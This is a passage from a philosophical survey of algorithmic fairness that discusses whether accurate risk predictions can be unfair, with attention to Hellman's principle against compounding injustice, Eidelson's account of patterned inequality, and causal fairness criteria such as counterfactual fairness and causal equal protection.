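Someone might also defend Laufer's algorithm because it predicts every individual correctly. If the record is true, each Black defendant who scores 1 does reoffend. In the milder version, the 40 Black defendants who do not reoffend all score 0. Nobody goes to jail because of what other members of their race do, so Viganò and colleagues' complaint about judging people by other people's behaviour seems not to apply.

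But it is possible to be right about someone without judging them as an individual. If an officer believed that all Black men reoffend, and this happened to be true where he worked, he would be right about every Black man he met, but only because he had noticed the man's race. The algorithm in Laufer's original example works in much the same way, since its inputs identify race. The defence is stronger for the milder version, where the algorithm has to distinguish between people of the same race.

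Even there, the defence doesn't answer Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach. Their lender assesses A's risk correctly and doesn't confuse her with anyone else. They object that the lender ignores why she has that risk, and a more individual prediction would leave that out too.

No existing tool can use this defence either. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai put the accuracy of COMPAS at around 65%. People it wrongly flags can complain of error as well as injustice, and the perfect predictor is useful to philosophers because it removes the complaint of error.

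### Different base rates without injustice

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden says that an omniscient algorithm would presumably not be unfair "simply in virtue of differing base rates". He is right about cases where injustice plays no part in the difference. People in their early twenties commit more crimes than people in their sixties, and a perfect predictor would flag far more of them. Even if some of that difference has unjust causes, much of it probably comes from aging. Young people might object to being detained before they have done anything wrong, but so could an older person whom the algorithm flagged. The idea that Laufer reports is therefore too broad as he states it, because treating groups differently is not enough to make an unbiased predictor untenable.

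Race in the United States is a harder case for Hedden because, as he acknowledges, race affects people's behaviour and the features used in predictions, whereas the rooms in his coin example have no effect on the coins. If discrimination against Black people led to the reoffending in Laufer's example, race helps explain the scores through its effect on what people did, and the predictor meets Hedden's causal condition for unfairness. The coin example therefore can't show that this predictor is fair.

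The predictor may still be fair, because Hedden's condition is necessary for unfairness but not sufficient. Suppose that past housing discrimination left many Black families living beside a highway, which gave more of their children asthma. If a doctor diagnoses the children correctly, race helps explain the diagnoses, but few people would call them unfair. A diagnosis normally leads to treatment, whereas a high risk score can lead to jail. In Laufer's example, the burden that the court adds by acting on the score seems more objectionable than the score's accuracy.

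Hedden can accept this, since he allows that the injustice may lie in society or in the decisions that people base on a prediction. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach define a procedure as the whole sequence of algorithm and human response, so for them an unjust response makes the procedure unjust. Much of the disagreement about whether an unbiased predictor can be unfair is therefore about what the word "unfair" should apply to. The rest is about the duties of a lender or court that did not cause the injustice but would add to its effects by acting on an accurate score.

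## Whether past injustice makes accurate predictions wrong to use

A lender that refuses a loan to a victim of discrimination may have judged the risk correctly and had no part in the discrimination. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach would still ask for leniency, but they don't fully explain why a history of injustice should count when a history of bad luck does not. Two legal scholars offer rival explanations of how acting on an accurate prediction could be wrong. Hellman looks at how the person came to be a risk, and thinks that someone who penalises the effects of an injustice becomes partly responsible for them. In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, Eidelson (2021) looks at how a society is affected when its institutions keep making such decisions, whatever the history behind them.

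### The reason not to compound an injustice

An injustice may create duties even for people who didn't commit it, such as working for juster institutions or helping to compensate the victims. Hellman is interested in a duty that arises when such people merely deal with a victim, for example as an insurer or employer. Her principle is that if an action will compound a prior injustice, that is a reason against the action.

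To compound an injustice, an actor has to engage with it, by taking it or its immediate effects as a reason for acting, and the action has to deepen or prolong the harm. *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (Hellman 2018) gives an example, which Eidelson recounts, of how an action can meet the second condition without meeting the first. An entrepreneur opens a business down the street from a competitor who is struggling after a robbery. The new business will make the effects of the robbery worse, but the entrepreneur compounds the injustice only if the robbery, or the trouble it caused, was a reason for opening there and then.

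Hellman's simplest case is Amy, a victim of domestic abuse, who is more likely than other women to die in the coming year. A life insurer that sets its prices by risk will charge her more. Leaving her partner wouldn't help, because women who leave are especially likely to be killed. The insurer uses the abuse to set her premium, which adds a financial cost to the physical and emotional harm.

Aliyah went to a school that was poor because of an unjust distribution of resources, and an employer rejects her because she lacks the skills it wants. The employer is responding to her skills and may know nothing about her school. Hellman counts this as compounding too, because the employer chooses its own criteria and can't ignore that some applicants have poor skills because of injustice. This is why her first condition covers the immediate effects of an injustice as well as the injustice itself.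 Including these effects makes the condition apply to many more cases, since almost every employer selects for skill, while few insurers ask about abuse.

In Darnell's case, employers seldom interview him because his name sounds Black, and they undervalue his credentials when they do, so he earns less than he otherwise would. A lender knows that relying on income excludes many Black applicants, so it uses machine learning to find other predictors and settles on credit history, health and marital status. But low pay may have damaged Darnell's credit, the stress of discrimination can harm a person's health, and men with low salaries are less likely to marry. The new model uses neither his race nor his income, but it still penalises him for the effects of that discrimination. Hellman wants lenders to keep looking for better predictors, but to search deliberately for ones that have less to do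 with past injustice.

A lender usually can't know why a particular applicant has poor credit. Hellman answers that people have to act on the best evidence available, and that the reason not to hold poor credit against someone gets stronger as injustice becomes a more likely cause of it. But the most obvious evidence that discrimination damaged Darnell's credit is that he is Black, so a lender that ignores race may be unable to distinguish him from a white applicant who forgot to pay his bills. If the lender does consider race, it gives Darnell the benefit of a generalisation about Black applicants, some of whom also just forgot to pay.

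### How much the reason weighs

Hellman claims only that compounding a past injustice counts against an action, and other reasons can outweigh it. She imagines someone whose partner is abusive because he suffered abuse. Leaving him will add to the harm he has suffered, which is a reason to hesitate, or to give him time to seek help. But that reason is not strong enough to require anyone to stay with a dangerous partner.

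In Amy's case, Hellman thinks the insurer should give way, and it needn't go bankrupt, because it can spread the cost among its customers. Suppose 20 of its 1,000 customers are victims of abuse, and each costs an extra $500 a year to insure. Charging everyone $10 more would cover this. But a rival that charges victims the full extra $500 can charge everybody else $10 less, so the first insurer will lose customers. Hellman therefore favours a law that binds all insurers. According to a 2015 article she cites, 42 states had laws banning at least some kinds of insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence.

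Hellman is less sure about Aliyah and Darnell. Employers and lenders have good reasons to want skilled workers and safe borrowers, and the principle may help only applicants who fall just short. A bank that normally accepts a 10% risk of default might have to accept Darnell at 11% but not at 30%. She concedes that this would not change much, but it would explain why many people think an employer should prefer a slightly less qualified applicant from a disadvantaged group.

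Hellman also considers bad luck. Brett's father and older brother are both in prison, and Brett himself went to prison for a crime he committed at 18. He is now up for parole, and the data suggest that people from criminal families reoffend more. Brett could have such a family without anyone having wronged him. If it still seems wrong to hold his family against him, there may also be a reason not to compound misfortune. Hellman does not reject this idea, though she is more confident about injustice. This concession could considerably weaken her argument. If misfortune counts for as much as injustice, the history of wrongdoing adds nothing to the argument, which then rests on concern for people who are badly off through no fault of their own.

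### How accurate selection keeps a pattern going

*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams about a society that gives warriors the best food, housing, pay and respect. At sixteen, everyone competes to become a warrior, and an algorithm chooses the winners using only features that matter on the battlefield. Warriors' children are better fed and better trained, so even if the algorithm makes no mistakes, they win more of the places and pass the same advantages on to their own children.

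Eidelson argues that inequality does special damage when it is patterned, that is, when it follows a socially important identity such as race or sex. One reason is that stereotypes can be self-fulfilling. Once race correlates with something employers can't easily see, such as training, they have an incentive to use race as a stand-in for it. Workers then adjust to what they expect employers to do. Suppose that training costs a worker 10 and a good job is worth 30. If employers hire half of the trained workers in one group, training is worth 15 on average, so workers in that group will get it. If employers doubt that members of another group are trained and hire only a quarter of those who are, training is worth 7.5 to them, less than it costs, so they won't get it. The employers' belief is then true, even if the two groups started with the same abilities.

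Because American neighbourhoods and social networks largely follow racial lines, a setback for one Black worker also affects others in the same community. A worker who is refused a job, for example, can't recommend a cousin to that employer. Where legal work is scarce, people also have more incentive to steal or sell drugs. A hundred job refusals in one neighbourhood can therefore do more harm than a hundred scattered across a city.

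When stigma leads people to associate a group with crime, they will read its members' ambiguous behaviour as criminal and be slower to see the group's poverty as a problem that calls for help. Eidelson's example is the contrast between America's responses to crack in Black communities and to opioids in white ones.

A group-blind algorithm can help produce the patterns on which people base racial stereotypes, even though it doesn't stereotype anyone by race itself. If a bank's model turns down most Black applicants, fewer of them will own homes or start businesses, and employers and police officers who notice this may stereotype Black people as a result.

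Like the complaint about Laufer's perfect predictor, this objection doesn't depend on error. Eidelson says it would apply even if an omniscient employer hired exactly the people who would perform best, since past disadvantage would keep many members of some groups out of that set. Real predictions reduce those groups' share further. Suppose that the best 100 future workers include 70 people from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged one. If 90% of the 70 have impressive records but only half of the 30 do, an employer who relies on records could identify 63 people from the first group and 15 from the second. The disadvantaged group's share falls from 30% to 19%, because its best workers are less likely to have the kind of record that other successful people have.

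Eidelson doesn't deny that oppression produced racial inequality in the United States. But he thinks the case for reducing it would be no weaker if the same facts had come about innocently, because isolation, stigma and self-confirming stereotypes would still do the same harm. His argument therefore doesn't treat one race as owing a debt to another. In practice, the same distribution of jobs and wealth would probably do less harm if it had come about innocently, since much of the stigma attached to being Black comes from slavery and segregation. That doesn't refute him, because his claim is about a society with the same stigma as well as the same distribution.

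He uses the same idea to explain much of discrimination law. Bans on direct discrimination, rules against disparate impact and voluntary affirmative action can all put more members of a disadvantaged group in good positions than unrestricted selection would. If the pattern is harmful in itself, it is worth changing even when the employer's original choices were rational and unbiased.

### Two defendants and a mortgage rule

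The two views differ in the following case. Two defendants each have a 40% chance of reoffending, and a court detains anyone above 30%. Both are high-risk largely because they are poor. One is poor because employers discriminated against him, and the other because an illness ended his career. Hellman's principle gives the court a reason not to detain the victim of discrimination, but no such reason for the man who fell ill, unless misfortune also counts.

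Eidelson thinks the state owes a victim of injustice what it owes anyone else who is equally badly off, equally responsible for his circumstances and equally dangerous. The two defendants therefore have the same personal claim, and any reason to treat them differently has to come from the effect on the pattern of inequality. If both are Black, detaining either one may add to racial inequality, whatever caused his poverty.

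Now suppose that the man who fell ill is Black and the other is a white man whom employers blacklisted for exposing a fraud. Hellman's reason favours the white man, while Eidelson's favours the Black man. The white man could complain that the court is treating him worse because releasing him wouldn't improve a racial statistic. Eidelson accepts something close to this. He says that discrimination law protects some people but not others who are just as badly off, and that it does so because helping the first group changes the pattern, not because its members deserve more. That is easier to accept when a company is hiring than when a court is deciding whom to lock up.

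The effect of detention on the pattern is also hard to predict. A Black defendant who is jailed may lose his job, and his children may lose the income they depend on. If he is released and then commits a robbery, he may hurt neighbours who are also Black and poor.

Eidelson says explicitly that his argument depends on such effects. He imagines a bank whose cautious and accurate lending rule approves very few Black applicants. Relaxing the rule would reduce the disparity, but many of the new borrowers would default and go bankrupt or lose their homes. If the change would, on balance, set back efforts to reduce patterned inequality, his argument supports keeping the original rule, even though it produces a greater disparity in loans.

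Hellman would agree in the following invented case. Suppose a borrower who repays gains $20,000 and one who defaults loses $40,000. If 40% of the new borrowers would default, each has an expected loss of $4,000 (0.6 × 20,000 − 0.4 × 40,000). Refusing them probably doesn't worsen the effects of past discrimination, so refusal doesn't meet Hellman's second condition, at least if she measures harm by an applicant's expected gain or loss. Both views then support the original rule.

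If 30% would default, each new borrower can expect to gain $2,000, and refusing someone whose low income results from discrimination compounds that injustice. But if each foreclosure also costs the neighbours $10,000 by lowering the value of their homes, 100 new loans would gain the borrowers $200,000 and cost their neighbours $300,000. If the neighbours are Black too, Eidelson's argument supports refusing the loans. Hellman's principle still counts against refusing, because it concerns what the bank does to each applicant, though she could agree that the harm to the neighbours matters more.

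### Whether compounding is a separate wrong

Eidelson doubts that Hellman has identified a distinct wrong. He takes her examples and removes the other considerations that could explain why the conduct in them seems wrong. Amy, for instance, is already worse off than most people through no fault of her own. Many philosophers think this alone makes it worse to burden her further, a view Eidelson calls prioritarian regard. On this view, it doesn't matter whether a crime or an illness put her in that position, or whether the insurer's reason for burdening her has anything to do with what happened to her.

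Prioritarian regard can't justify discrimination law by itself, as Eidelson admits. It has no special connection to race or sex, and an employer could often help the worst-off people more by ignoring disparate impact and giving the money it saved to charity. But prioritarian regard may explain much of the sympathy for Amy's case.

Another part of the explanation is that the insurer may seem to accept abuse by treating it as one more variable in a pricing formula. Eidelson tests this idea with the case of a wealthy woman who recently moved to the United States from Africa and has suffered little racial injustice. An employer rejects her because Black candidates are less qualified on average, which is itself a result of injustice. The employer hasn't compounded any injustice to her, but its decision seems objectionable in the same way as the insurer's. Eidelson concludes that the trouble in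 both cases is that the insurer and the employer seem comfortable with an unjust state of affairs.

This worry disappears when the decision-maker isn't making use of an injustice. In one of Hellman's cases, a state is choosing prisoners for early release, and having been abused as a child predicts reoffending. She thinks the state has a strong reason not to use that history. Eidelson changes the case so that the state uses a personality test that measures propensity for violence, and one man fails it because abuse affected his personality. The test would be just as useful in a world without child abuse, and the state has no interest in how anyone's personality developed. Eidelson thinks the man is owed the same concern as anyone equally badly off, but sees no further objection to using the test.

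He makes a similar argument about the robbery. A company that always opens branches where there is unmet demand does not wrong a shopkeeper by opening one nearby, even if the demand exists because robbers crippled the shop. Staying away would be charity, and probably misdirected, since other people need the money more.

Hellman can say that the state and the company still use the effects of the wrong against its victim. Eidelson replies that they do so only in a sense that has no moral force. It is plausible that someone engages with an injustice when they treat the wrong as a reason, but much less so when their reason is a bad test result that a wrong helped cause. Hellman already accepts that a person who knowingly worsens the effects of an injustice doesn't compound it if their reasons are independent of it. The prior wrong plays no greater part in the thinking of the official who reads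 the test than in that person's.

Hellman replied in the same volume of the *American Journal of Law and Equality*, in *Personal Responsibility in an Unjust World*. Eidelson reports that she still thinks compounding injustice is wrong in itself, whatever it expresses. She suggests that her intuitions and Eidelson's may simply differ, and invites readers to consult their own. Eidelson agrees that readers should do this, but asks them to consider whether the general principle is plausible as well as how they react to particular cases.

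Amy's case is a poor test because many other things could explain the reaction to it. For example, if insurers charged more for a history of abuse, some women would hide it from their doctors. A better test would compare Amy with a woman who is equally badly off and at equal risk, but whose risk comes from an inherited heart condition. Anyone who thinks that charging Amy more is worse, even after setting aside stigma and incentives, has some reason to side with Hellman, while anyone who sees no difference should side with Eidelson.

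The personality test is a strong objection to the step Hellman takes with Aliyah, where the employer cares about skill and not about schools. But our reaction may change if the abuse happened in a state-run home. A prisoner abused there seems to have a complaint against the state that others with the same test result lack. This case still doesn't support Hellman's general principle, because it may only show that the state owes him compensation, which she treats as a different duty. Her principle is supposed to bind people who did nothing wrong earlier.

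In *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, Lippert-Rasmussen takes a position between them. He thinks a duty not to further harm people who are already unjustly worse off explains the intuitions better, perhaps together with a duty not to implicate ourselves in injustice. If Amy's insurer raises her premium because of a heart condition unconnected with the abuse, it doesn't compound the abuse in Hellman's sense, but it does further harm someone whom injustice has already left worse off. Unlike prioritarian regard, Lippert-Rasmussen's duty distinguishes injustice from bad luck. It would favour the defendant whom employers discriminated against over the equally poor one who fell ill, even if the first man's risk came entirely from his age.

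The difference matters for tools like COMPAS. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, describes the complaint that such tools compound injustice because the information they use to disadvantage people reflects earlier unjust disadvantage. If Hellman is right, a court could meet this complaint by finding predictors that injustice has not affected. If the duty is instead to avoid adding harm, changing the predictors achieves nothing if the court still detains the same people.

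### Explaining the wrong by harm alone

Thomsen's simpler explanation, in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, is that a group-blind system's unequal effects on groups are morally bad when and because they cause harm. In his view, this harm is a reason against using the system, but other reasons may outweigh it.

Thomsen first argues that unequal results are not bad in themselves. In one case, a hospital's algorithm diagnoses tumours correctly for 99% of majority patients and 95% of minority patients. If nobody can improve the diagnoses for the minority, accuracy can be equalised only by misdiagnosing another four in every hundred majority patients. That would harm them and help no one, so he concludes that there is no reason at all to do it. He rejects equal rates of positive diagnoses and equal proportions of false positives and false negatives on the basis of similar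 cases.

Whether the 95% figure involves any harm depends on the alternatives. If better training would help minority patients without reducing accuracy for the majority, the hospital harms them by not providing it. If no improvement is possible, their extra misdiagnoses are bad luck and the algorithm is not to blame. The difficult case is when the hospital can improve accuracy for the minority only by reducing it for the majority.

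The harm also depends on what follows from a prediction. A patient wants a correct diagnosis, because missing a cancer and treating a harmless lump are both bad for him. But a prisoner applying for parole wants the algorithm to rate him low-risk whether or not he is, because even a correct prediction that he will reoffend is bad for him if it keeps him in prison. So on Thomsen's account, as on Eidelson's, there can be something bad about using a predictor that never makes a mistake, though preventing the crime may justify using it.

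Thomsen sees a problem with this account when the number of bad outcomes is fixed and the algorithm only determines who gets them. If a university has 100 places and 500 applicants, it will refuse 400 whatever algorithm it uses, and favouring minority applicants would only change which 400. Refusing mostly minority applicants therefore seems to do no more harm than refusing mostly majority ones. Thomsen calls this the "musical chairs" objection.

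He answers that the same refusal hurts some people more than others. Suppose a refusal does three units of harm to an applicant from a poor family and one unit to anyone else. If 100 of the 400 refusals go to poor applicants, the total harm is 600. If the university moves 20 of those refusals to other applicants, the total falls to 560, although it still refuses 400 people. Past discrimination has left many minority applicants poor, so an algorithm that refuses more of them will often do more harm overall. Ana's case in Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach's argument works the same way.

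Groups can be vulnerable as well as individuals. Thomsen imagines a hospital that diagnoses majority patients with an algorithm and minority patients by tossing a coin. Besides being misdiagnosed, minority patients would feel humiliated when they found out, and other people might take the practice as evidence that minority patients matter less. Thomsen thinks the unequal effects of a group-blind system can also cause stigma and loss of trust, which harm even people the algorithm never assessed. His account overlaps with Eidelson's here. Patterned inequality is bad largely because it harms people, so someone who counts every harm should count the damage Eidelson describes.

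History matters to Thomsen only because it has made some people more vulnerable. He would see no difference between the two poor defendants if detention would hurt them equally. But he does not claim that only harm can make discrimination bad, so his account doesn't rule out Hellman's principle.

Thomsen's proposal is also awkward for defenders of group-blindness, because the least harmful algorithm may not be group-blind. To minimise harm, developers need to know how badly each decision would affect each person. They rarely have that information and will often have to estimate it from group membership. He accepts that minimising harm will often require directly treating groups differently.

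### What these arguments condemn

None of these arguments shows that there is anything wrong with an accurate prediction before someone acts on it. The estimate that Amy is in danger could help the police protect her. Hellman sometimes writes as if making a prediction from a tainted input were enough to compound an injustice, but a prediction that nobody acts on doesn't make anyone worse off, so it can't meet her second condition. Eidelson cites advice from Kleinberg and others that a decision-maker who cares about the make-up of the selected group should keep the best available estimates and change how it uses them, for instance by setting different thresholds. Hedden can accept much of these arguments, since he already allows that acting on a fair prediction may be unjust.

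They may not all be talking about fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some scholars think fairness is always comparative, so that what is fair to one person depends on how others are treated. Amy's complaint doesn't seem to need a comparison, because she could object to paying for the abuse she suffered even if the insurer treated every customer's misfortunes the same way. Eidelson regrets the phrase "algorithmic fairness" because he thinks the case against discrimination never depended much on judging individual merit fairly.

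Another objection is that Hellman's principle applies too broadly. *Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) compares two systems for deciding where to send police patrols. One predicts crime from historical records. The other uses cameras spread evenly across the city. When someone reports a violent crime, it searches nearby footage for suspects and sends officers to the area. Segregation and poverty have concentrated violent crime in minority neighbourhoods, so both systems send more officers there, and innocent residents face more stops, searches and shootings. Loi and colleagues argue that the principle counts against both systems, although the camera system seems much less unfair.

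Hellman could answer that the reason against compounding is easier to outweigh when the police are responding to a crime in progress. That may justify using the cameras, but then urgency explains the difference rather than compounding. She could also say that a crime today is too remote from the segregation that contributed to it to count as an immediate effect. But Darnell's marital status is also a step or two removed from the discrimination he suffered, and she counts it. She acknowledges that her definition is rough and that it isn't clear how much engagement is enough.

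In other cases the principle is too narrow. Eidelson mentions a height requirement for prison guards that the Supreme Court considered in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977). The requirement kept out many more women than men, but no past wrong made women shorter. Hellman accepts that her principle doesn't cover every case of disparate impact. Eidelson's argument does cover the height requirement, because an unnecessary requirement of this kind helps keep women out of a traditionally male job.

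Eidelson's own argument has the opposite problem, because it applies to any accurate selection in an unequal society, including a surgeons' exam that human examiners mark perfectly. He accepts this and says that the problem was never specific to algorithms. But a court that convicts a guilty Black defendant may also add to the pattern, and nobody thinks it should acquit him for that reason. Eidelson can say that the reason exists but is outweighed, as Hellman says about the abusive partner. A judge with a risk score would still need to know how much weight to give that reason, and neither Eidelson nor Hellman explains how to work that out.

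## Fairness tests that take history into account

A judge who accepts that past injustice is a reason against acting on a risk score still has to decide how much it matters in a particular case. A formal fairness test might help, but the statistical criteria don't take history into account. Suppose two cities have identical tables of predictions and outcomes. In one city, group A reoffends more often because employers discriminate against it, and in the other because its members are younger. Any test that uses only the tables must produce the same result for both cities. A test can distinguish them only if it has another input, such as a causal model of how the data arose or a judgement about which inequalities are just.

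### Counterfactual fairness

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a prediction about a person as fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Checking this requires a causal model, which consists of observed facts, unobserved background factors, and equations for how each fact depends on the others. The diagram below is adapted from one of the paper's examples. Each arrow runs from a cause to an effect.

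```
Race → District → Prior arrests → Risk score
                        ↑
                    Offending
```

Segregated housing makes race affect where people live, and uneven policing makes the district affect arrests. To work out what score a Black defendant would have had if he were white, a statistician uses his records to estimate the background factors, changes his race in the model, and recalculates everything that depends on it. Write A for the group, X for the other recorded facts, U for the background factors and Ŷ for the prediction. The definition is then:

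P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Both sides of the equation describe the same person, whose actual group is a, but on the right side the model changes his group to a′. The simplest way to satisfy it is to use only inputs that race does not affect, which here rules out both district and prior arrests.

Counterfactual fairness can require an algorithm to use race. In another of Kusner and colleagues' examples, a car insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. People of one race also like red cars more, though they are no more aggressive. Suppose a driver's score for liking red equals his aggression score, plus 2 if he belongs to that race. A driver of that race who scores 5 for liking red has an aggression score of 3, so he would have scored 3 for liking red if he had belonged to the other race. An insurer that considers only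 his liking for red charges him extra because of his race, but it can correct for this by subtracting the 2 if it knows his race.

Counterfactual fairness takes history into account because it applies even to correct predictions. If discrimination in hiring causes more members of a racial group to default on loans, race is a cause of default, and a lender that predicted every default correctly would violate counterfactual fairness. Kusner and colleagues propose that the lender predict only from background factors that race did not affect. If these factors have the same distribution in both groups, the scores will too, which is statistical parity. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) states this connection in its title, where "demographic parity" is another name for statistical parity.

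But the definition treats every effect of a protected trait alike, whether or not injustice produced it. *Fairness on Principal Stratum* gives the example of a leg disability, which a college should ignore in admissions but a coach may consider when choosing runners. This is one reason some researchers forbid only the causal paths they consider suspect.

### Whether a model can change someone's race

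Counterfactuals about race rely on the assumption that race is distinct from its effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, reject this assumption. They dispute modularity, the idea that each arrow in a causal diagram represents a separate mechanism, which a modeller can change without disturbing the rest.

A well-known study examined graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. This gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. Causal modellers draw one arrow from sex to choice of department and another from sex to admission, and treat the second as discrimination. To measure it, they can imagine that everyone applies to the mathematics department, then compare how many would be admitted if every form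 were marked "male" with how many would be admitted if every form were marked "female".

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this treats sex as a bodily trait, like having size 8 feet, that happens to cause social facts. In their view, many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what it is to be a woman in a particular society, and race is similar. If a modeller takes away segregation, policing and everything else that comes with being Black in the United States, little remains beyond skin colour and ancestry. Yet racial discrimination is worse than ordinary irrationality because of what those traits mean socially. They would rather researchers diagram what makes up a group's social position, then debate which ways of acting on it are wrong.

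Kusner and colleagues hold fixed only what race does not affect, so their imaginary white defendant may live in a different district and have fewer arrests. This objection is often shortened to the claim that nobody can change race while holding everything else fixed, which does not apply to their test. The modeller still has to decide what stays the same, and *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that this means choosing which alternative worlds to consider. For example, a poor Black defendant, if white, might have grown up in an average white family or in one as poor as his own. Court records cannot show which to assume, and the choice could change his score considerably.

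This is a serious problem for calculating an individual's counterfactual score, but less so for the claim that segregation has raised arrests among Black people. That claim is about the effects of a policy, so it doesn't depend on what each defendant would have been like if they were white.

### Causal equal protection

Counterfactual fairness also has an odd result in criminal trials. Suppose fingerprints show that a Black man committed a burglary. If he had been white, he might have had a better job and never committed the burglary, so his conviction is counterfactually unfair. Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2024), in *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness*, think he has no complaint against the court, because the verdict would have differed only because the facts would have differed.

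Their principle, causal equal protection, is that people should not face a higher risk of a mistaken verdict because of their race or another socially important trait. For innocent defendants, it requires:

P(convicted | do(group = a), do(innocent)) = P(convicted | do(group = a′), do(innocent))

Here a and a′ are any two groups. The "do" means that the modeller sets a value instead of selecting the people who already have it. Setting people's status to innocent removes any influence that race has through guilt. Without the "do", the equation would require only equal false positive rates.

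Courts can satisfy causal equal protection while convicting innocent members of one group more often than innocent members of another. Suppose courts treat youth as evidence of violent crime. Innocent Muslims will be convicted more often than innocent Christians where Muslims are younger on average, and less often where they are older. Changing a man's religion would not change his age, so the courts satisfy causal equal protection with respect to religion, though they may be unfair to the young.

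A biased court can also have equal error rates. Suppose 20 of 100 white defendants are innocent and the jury convicts 2 of them. Prosecutors also charge Black people, but not white people, on flimsy evidence, so 60 of 100 Black defendants are innocent. The jury convicts 1 of the 40 innocent defendants with flimsy cases against them and 5 of the other 20. The false positive rate is 10% for both races. But if those 60 innocent Black defendants had been white, prosecutors would not have charged the 40, and the jury would have wrongly convicted about 2 people instead of 6.

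Di Bello and colleagues apply the principle to two kinds of evidence: diagnostic evidence, such as fingerprints, which the crime produces, and predictive evidence, such as a violent childhood, which makes a crime more likely beforehand. If poverty exposes children to violence, using that exposure against a defendant raises the risk of conviction for innocent poor people, which violates the principle. Using a footprint that matches the defendant's shoe size does not violate it. Although sex affects shoe size, the size is incriminating only because someone left a print at the scene.

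Diagnostic evidence can be biased too. If segregation leads more Black people to live near high-crime areas, witnesses will more often see innocent Black people close to a crime. Di Bello and colleagues would still allow eyewitness testimony, but they would give the same testimony less weight against a Black defendant to offset the influence of race on the evidence. Their principle can therefore require a court to consider race openly, which many defenders of equal treatment would find harder to accept than the original disparity.

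They respond only briefly to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, suggesting that a model could represent race through the strength of the connections between other facts instead of as a separate variable. They also leave open whether the principle applies outside trials. Risk scores would have difficulty satisfying it. A crime that hasn't happened can't have left physical evidence such as fingerprints, so all evidence about future offending is predictive, and race or class affects much of it.

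### When fairness requires equal selection rates

Whether a simpler test can be used could also depend on history. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, distinguish people's innate potential, the abilities they develop, and what an employer can measure of those abilities. A gap between groups may arise because one group has fewer chances to develop its potential, or because an employer's assessment underrates its abilities.

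They formulate what seems the natural rule: fairness requires equal selection rates if and only if the groups have equal innate potential and the gap was produced by either biased measurement or an unjust difference in life circumstances. The word "unjust" matters because some differences in circumstances may be innocent. If parents in one culture read more bedtime stories and their children do better at school, some philosophers would see no injustice. Applying the rule therefore requires a theory of justice as well as the facts.

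Hertweck and colleagues then argue against the rule with two invented cases. In the first, a painful and often fatal congenital disorder would naturally be equally common in two groups, but discrimination has forced mothers in the green group to live near polluting factories. A treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but gives the child monthly migraines. Suppose the disorder affects 20 of 1,000 green pregnancies and 5 of 1,000 orange ones, and a perfect test identifies them. Treating both groups at the same rate would mean leaving sick children untreated or giving healthy ones migraines. Nobody has reason to want that, even though injustice caused the whole difference between the groups.

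In the second case, rescue drones responding to a flood can save more lives in the crowded city than in the suburbs. The orange group lives mostly in the city and the green group mostly in the suburbs, simply because they prefer to. Sending the drones where they save the most people gives orange residents ten times the green residents' chance of rescue. Hertweck and colleagues think fairness favours more equal chances here, even though nobody has suffered an injustice, but they admit that this example is less conclusive.

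The disorder case shows that unjust causes don't always call for equal rates, but we can learn little about prisons from it. Everyone in that case wants an accurate prediction, whereas a defendant who will reoffend wants a low score. Hertweck and colleagues also draw a broader conclusion, which does apply to courts. They conclude that a fairness test should depend partly on how predictions help or harm people, not only on what caused the differences between groups.

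### Fair equality of chances

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, build both considerations into a general formula. Let J be whatever justifies giving people unequal outcomes, U the benefit or harm they receive, and G their membership of a socially important group. A procedure gives fair equality of chances if, for all groups g and g′ and every value j:

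E(U | g, j) = E(U | g′, j)

People with the same claim should have the same expected benefit, whatever their group. The procedure may make mistakes, as long as they do not systematically favour one group among people with equal claims. This is proposed as a necessary condition of fairness, not a complete account of it.

The formula becomes a different statistical criterion depending on what J and U stand for. Suppose a city gives cash to families to keep children in school. If being about to leave school justifies a grant, and the grant is the benefit, fairness requires equal error rates across groups. In the other example, a company tells amateur drivers whether it is safe for them to race. If the recommendation itself gives a driver a claim to survive, and survival is the benefit, fairness requires the recommendation to be equally reliable for every group. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari admit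 that the second result depends on an unusual view of what drivers are owed.

The formula helps with the conflict between criteria by showing what someone must believe to prefer one over another, but it can't establish which beliefs about sentencing are right. History affects the result only through the choice of J, so two judges who disagree about whether hardship should reduce a sentence could both use the formula and reach opposite conclusions.

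The authors also apply their principle to age and religion. If an error affects young people and one religious group remains younger than others over time, they consider the result unfair to that group, even though religion doesn't cause the error. Causal equal protection implies that it isn't unfair, although Loi is an author of both papers. The causal view better identifies whether a court has treated someone differently because of their religion, but a group that keeps suffering more wrongful convictions may reasonably care less about the reason.

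### Evidence that depends on injustice

In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi and colleagues look for the moral difference between their two policing systems, forecasts from past crime records and cameras that respond to reported crimes. Both send more officers to minority neighbourhoods, but the forecasts seem more unfair, and the authors think existing theories can't explain why.

Both systems have higher false positive rates in minority neighbourhoods. Even if a city equalised the two systems' error rates by demanding stronger evidence before acting on a forecast, the forecasts would still seem worse. The usual causal tests don't distinguish between the systems either, because race influences the output of both. The objection to compounding injustice also applies to both, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

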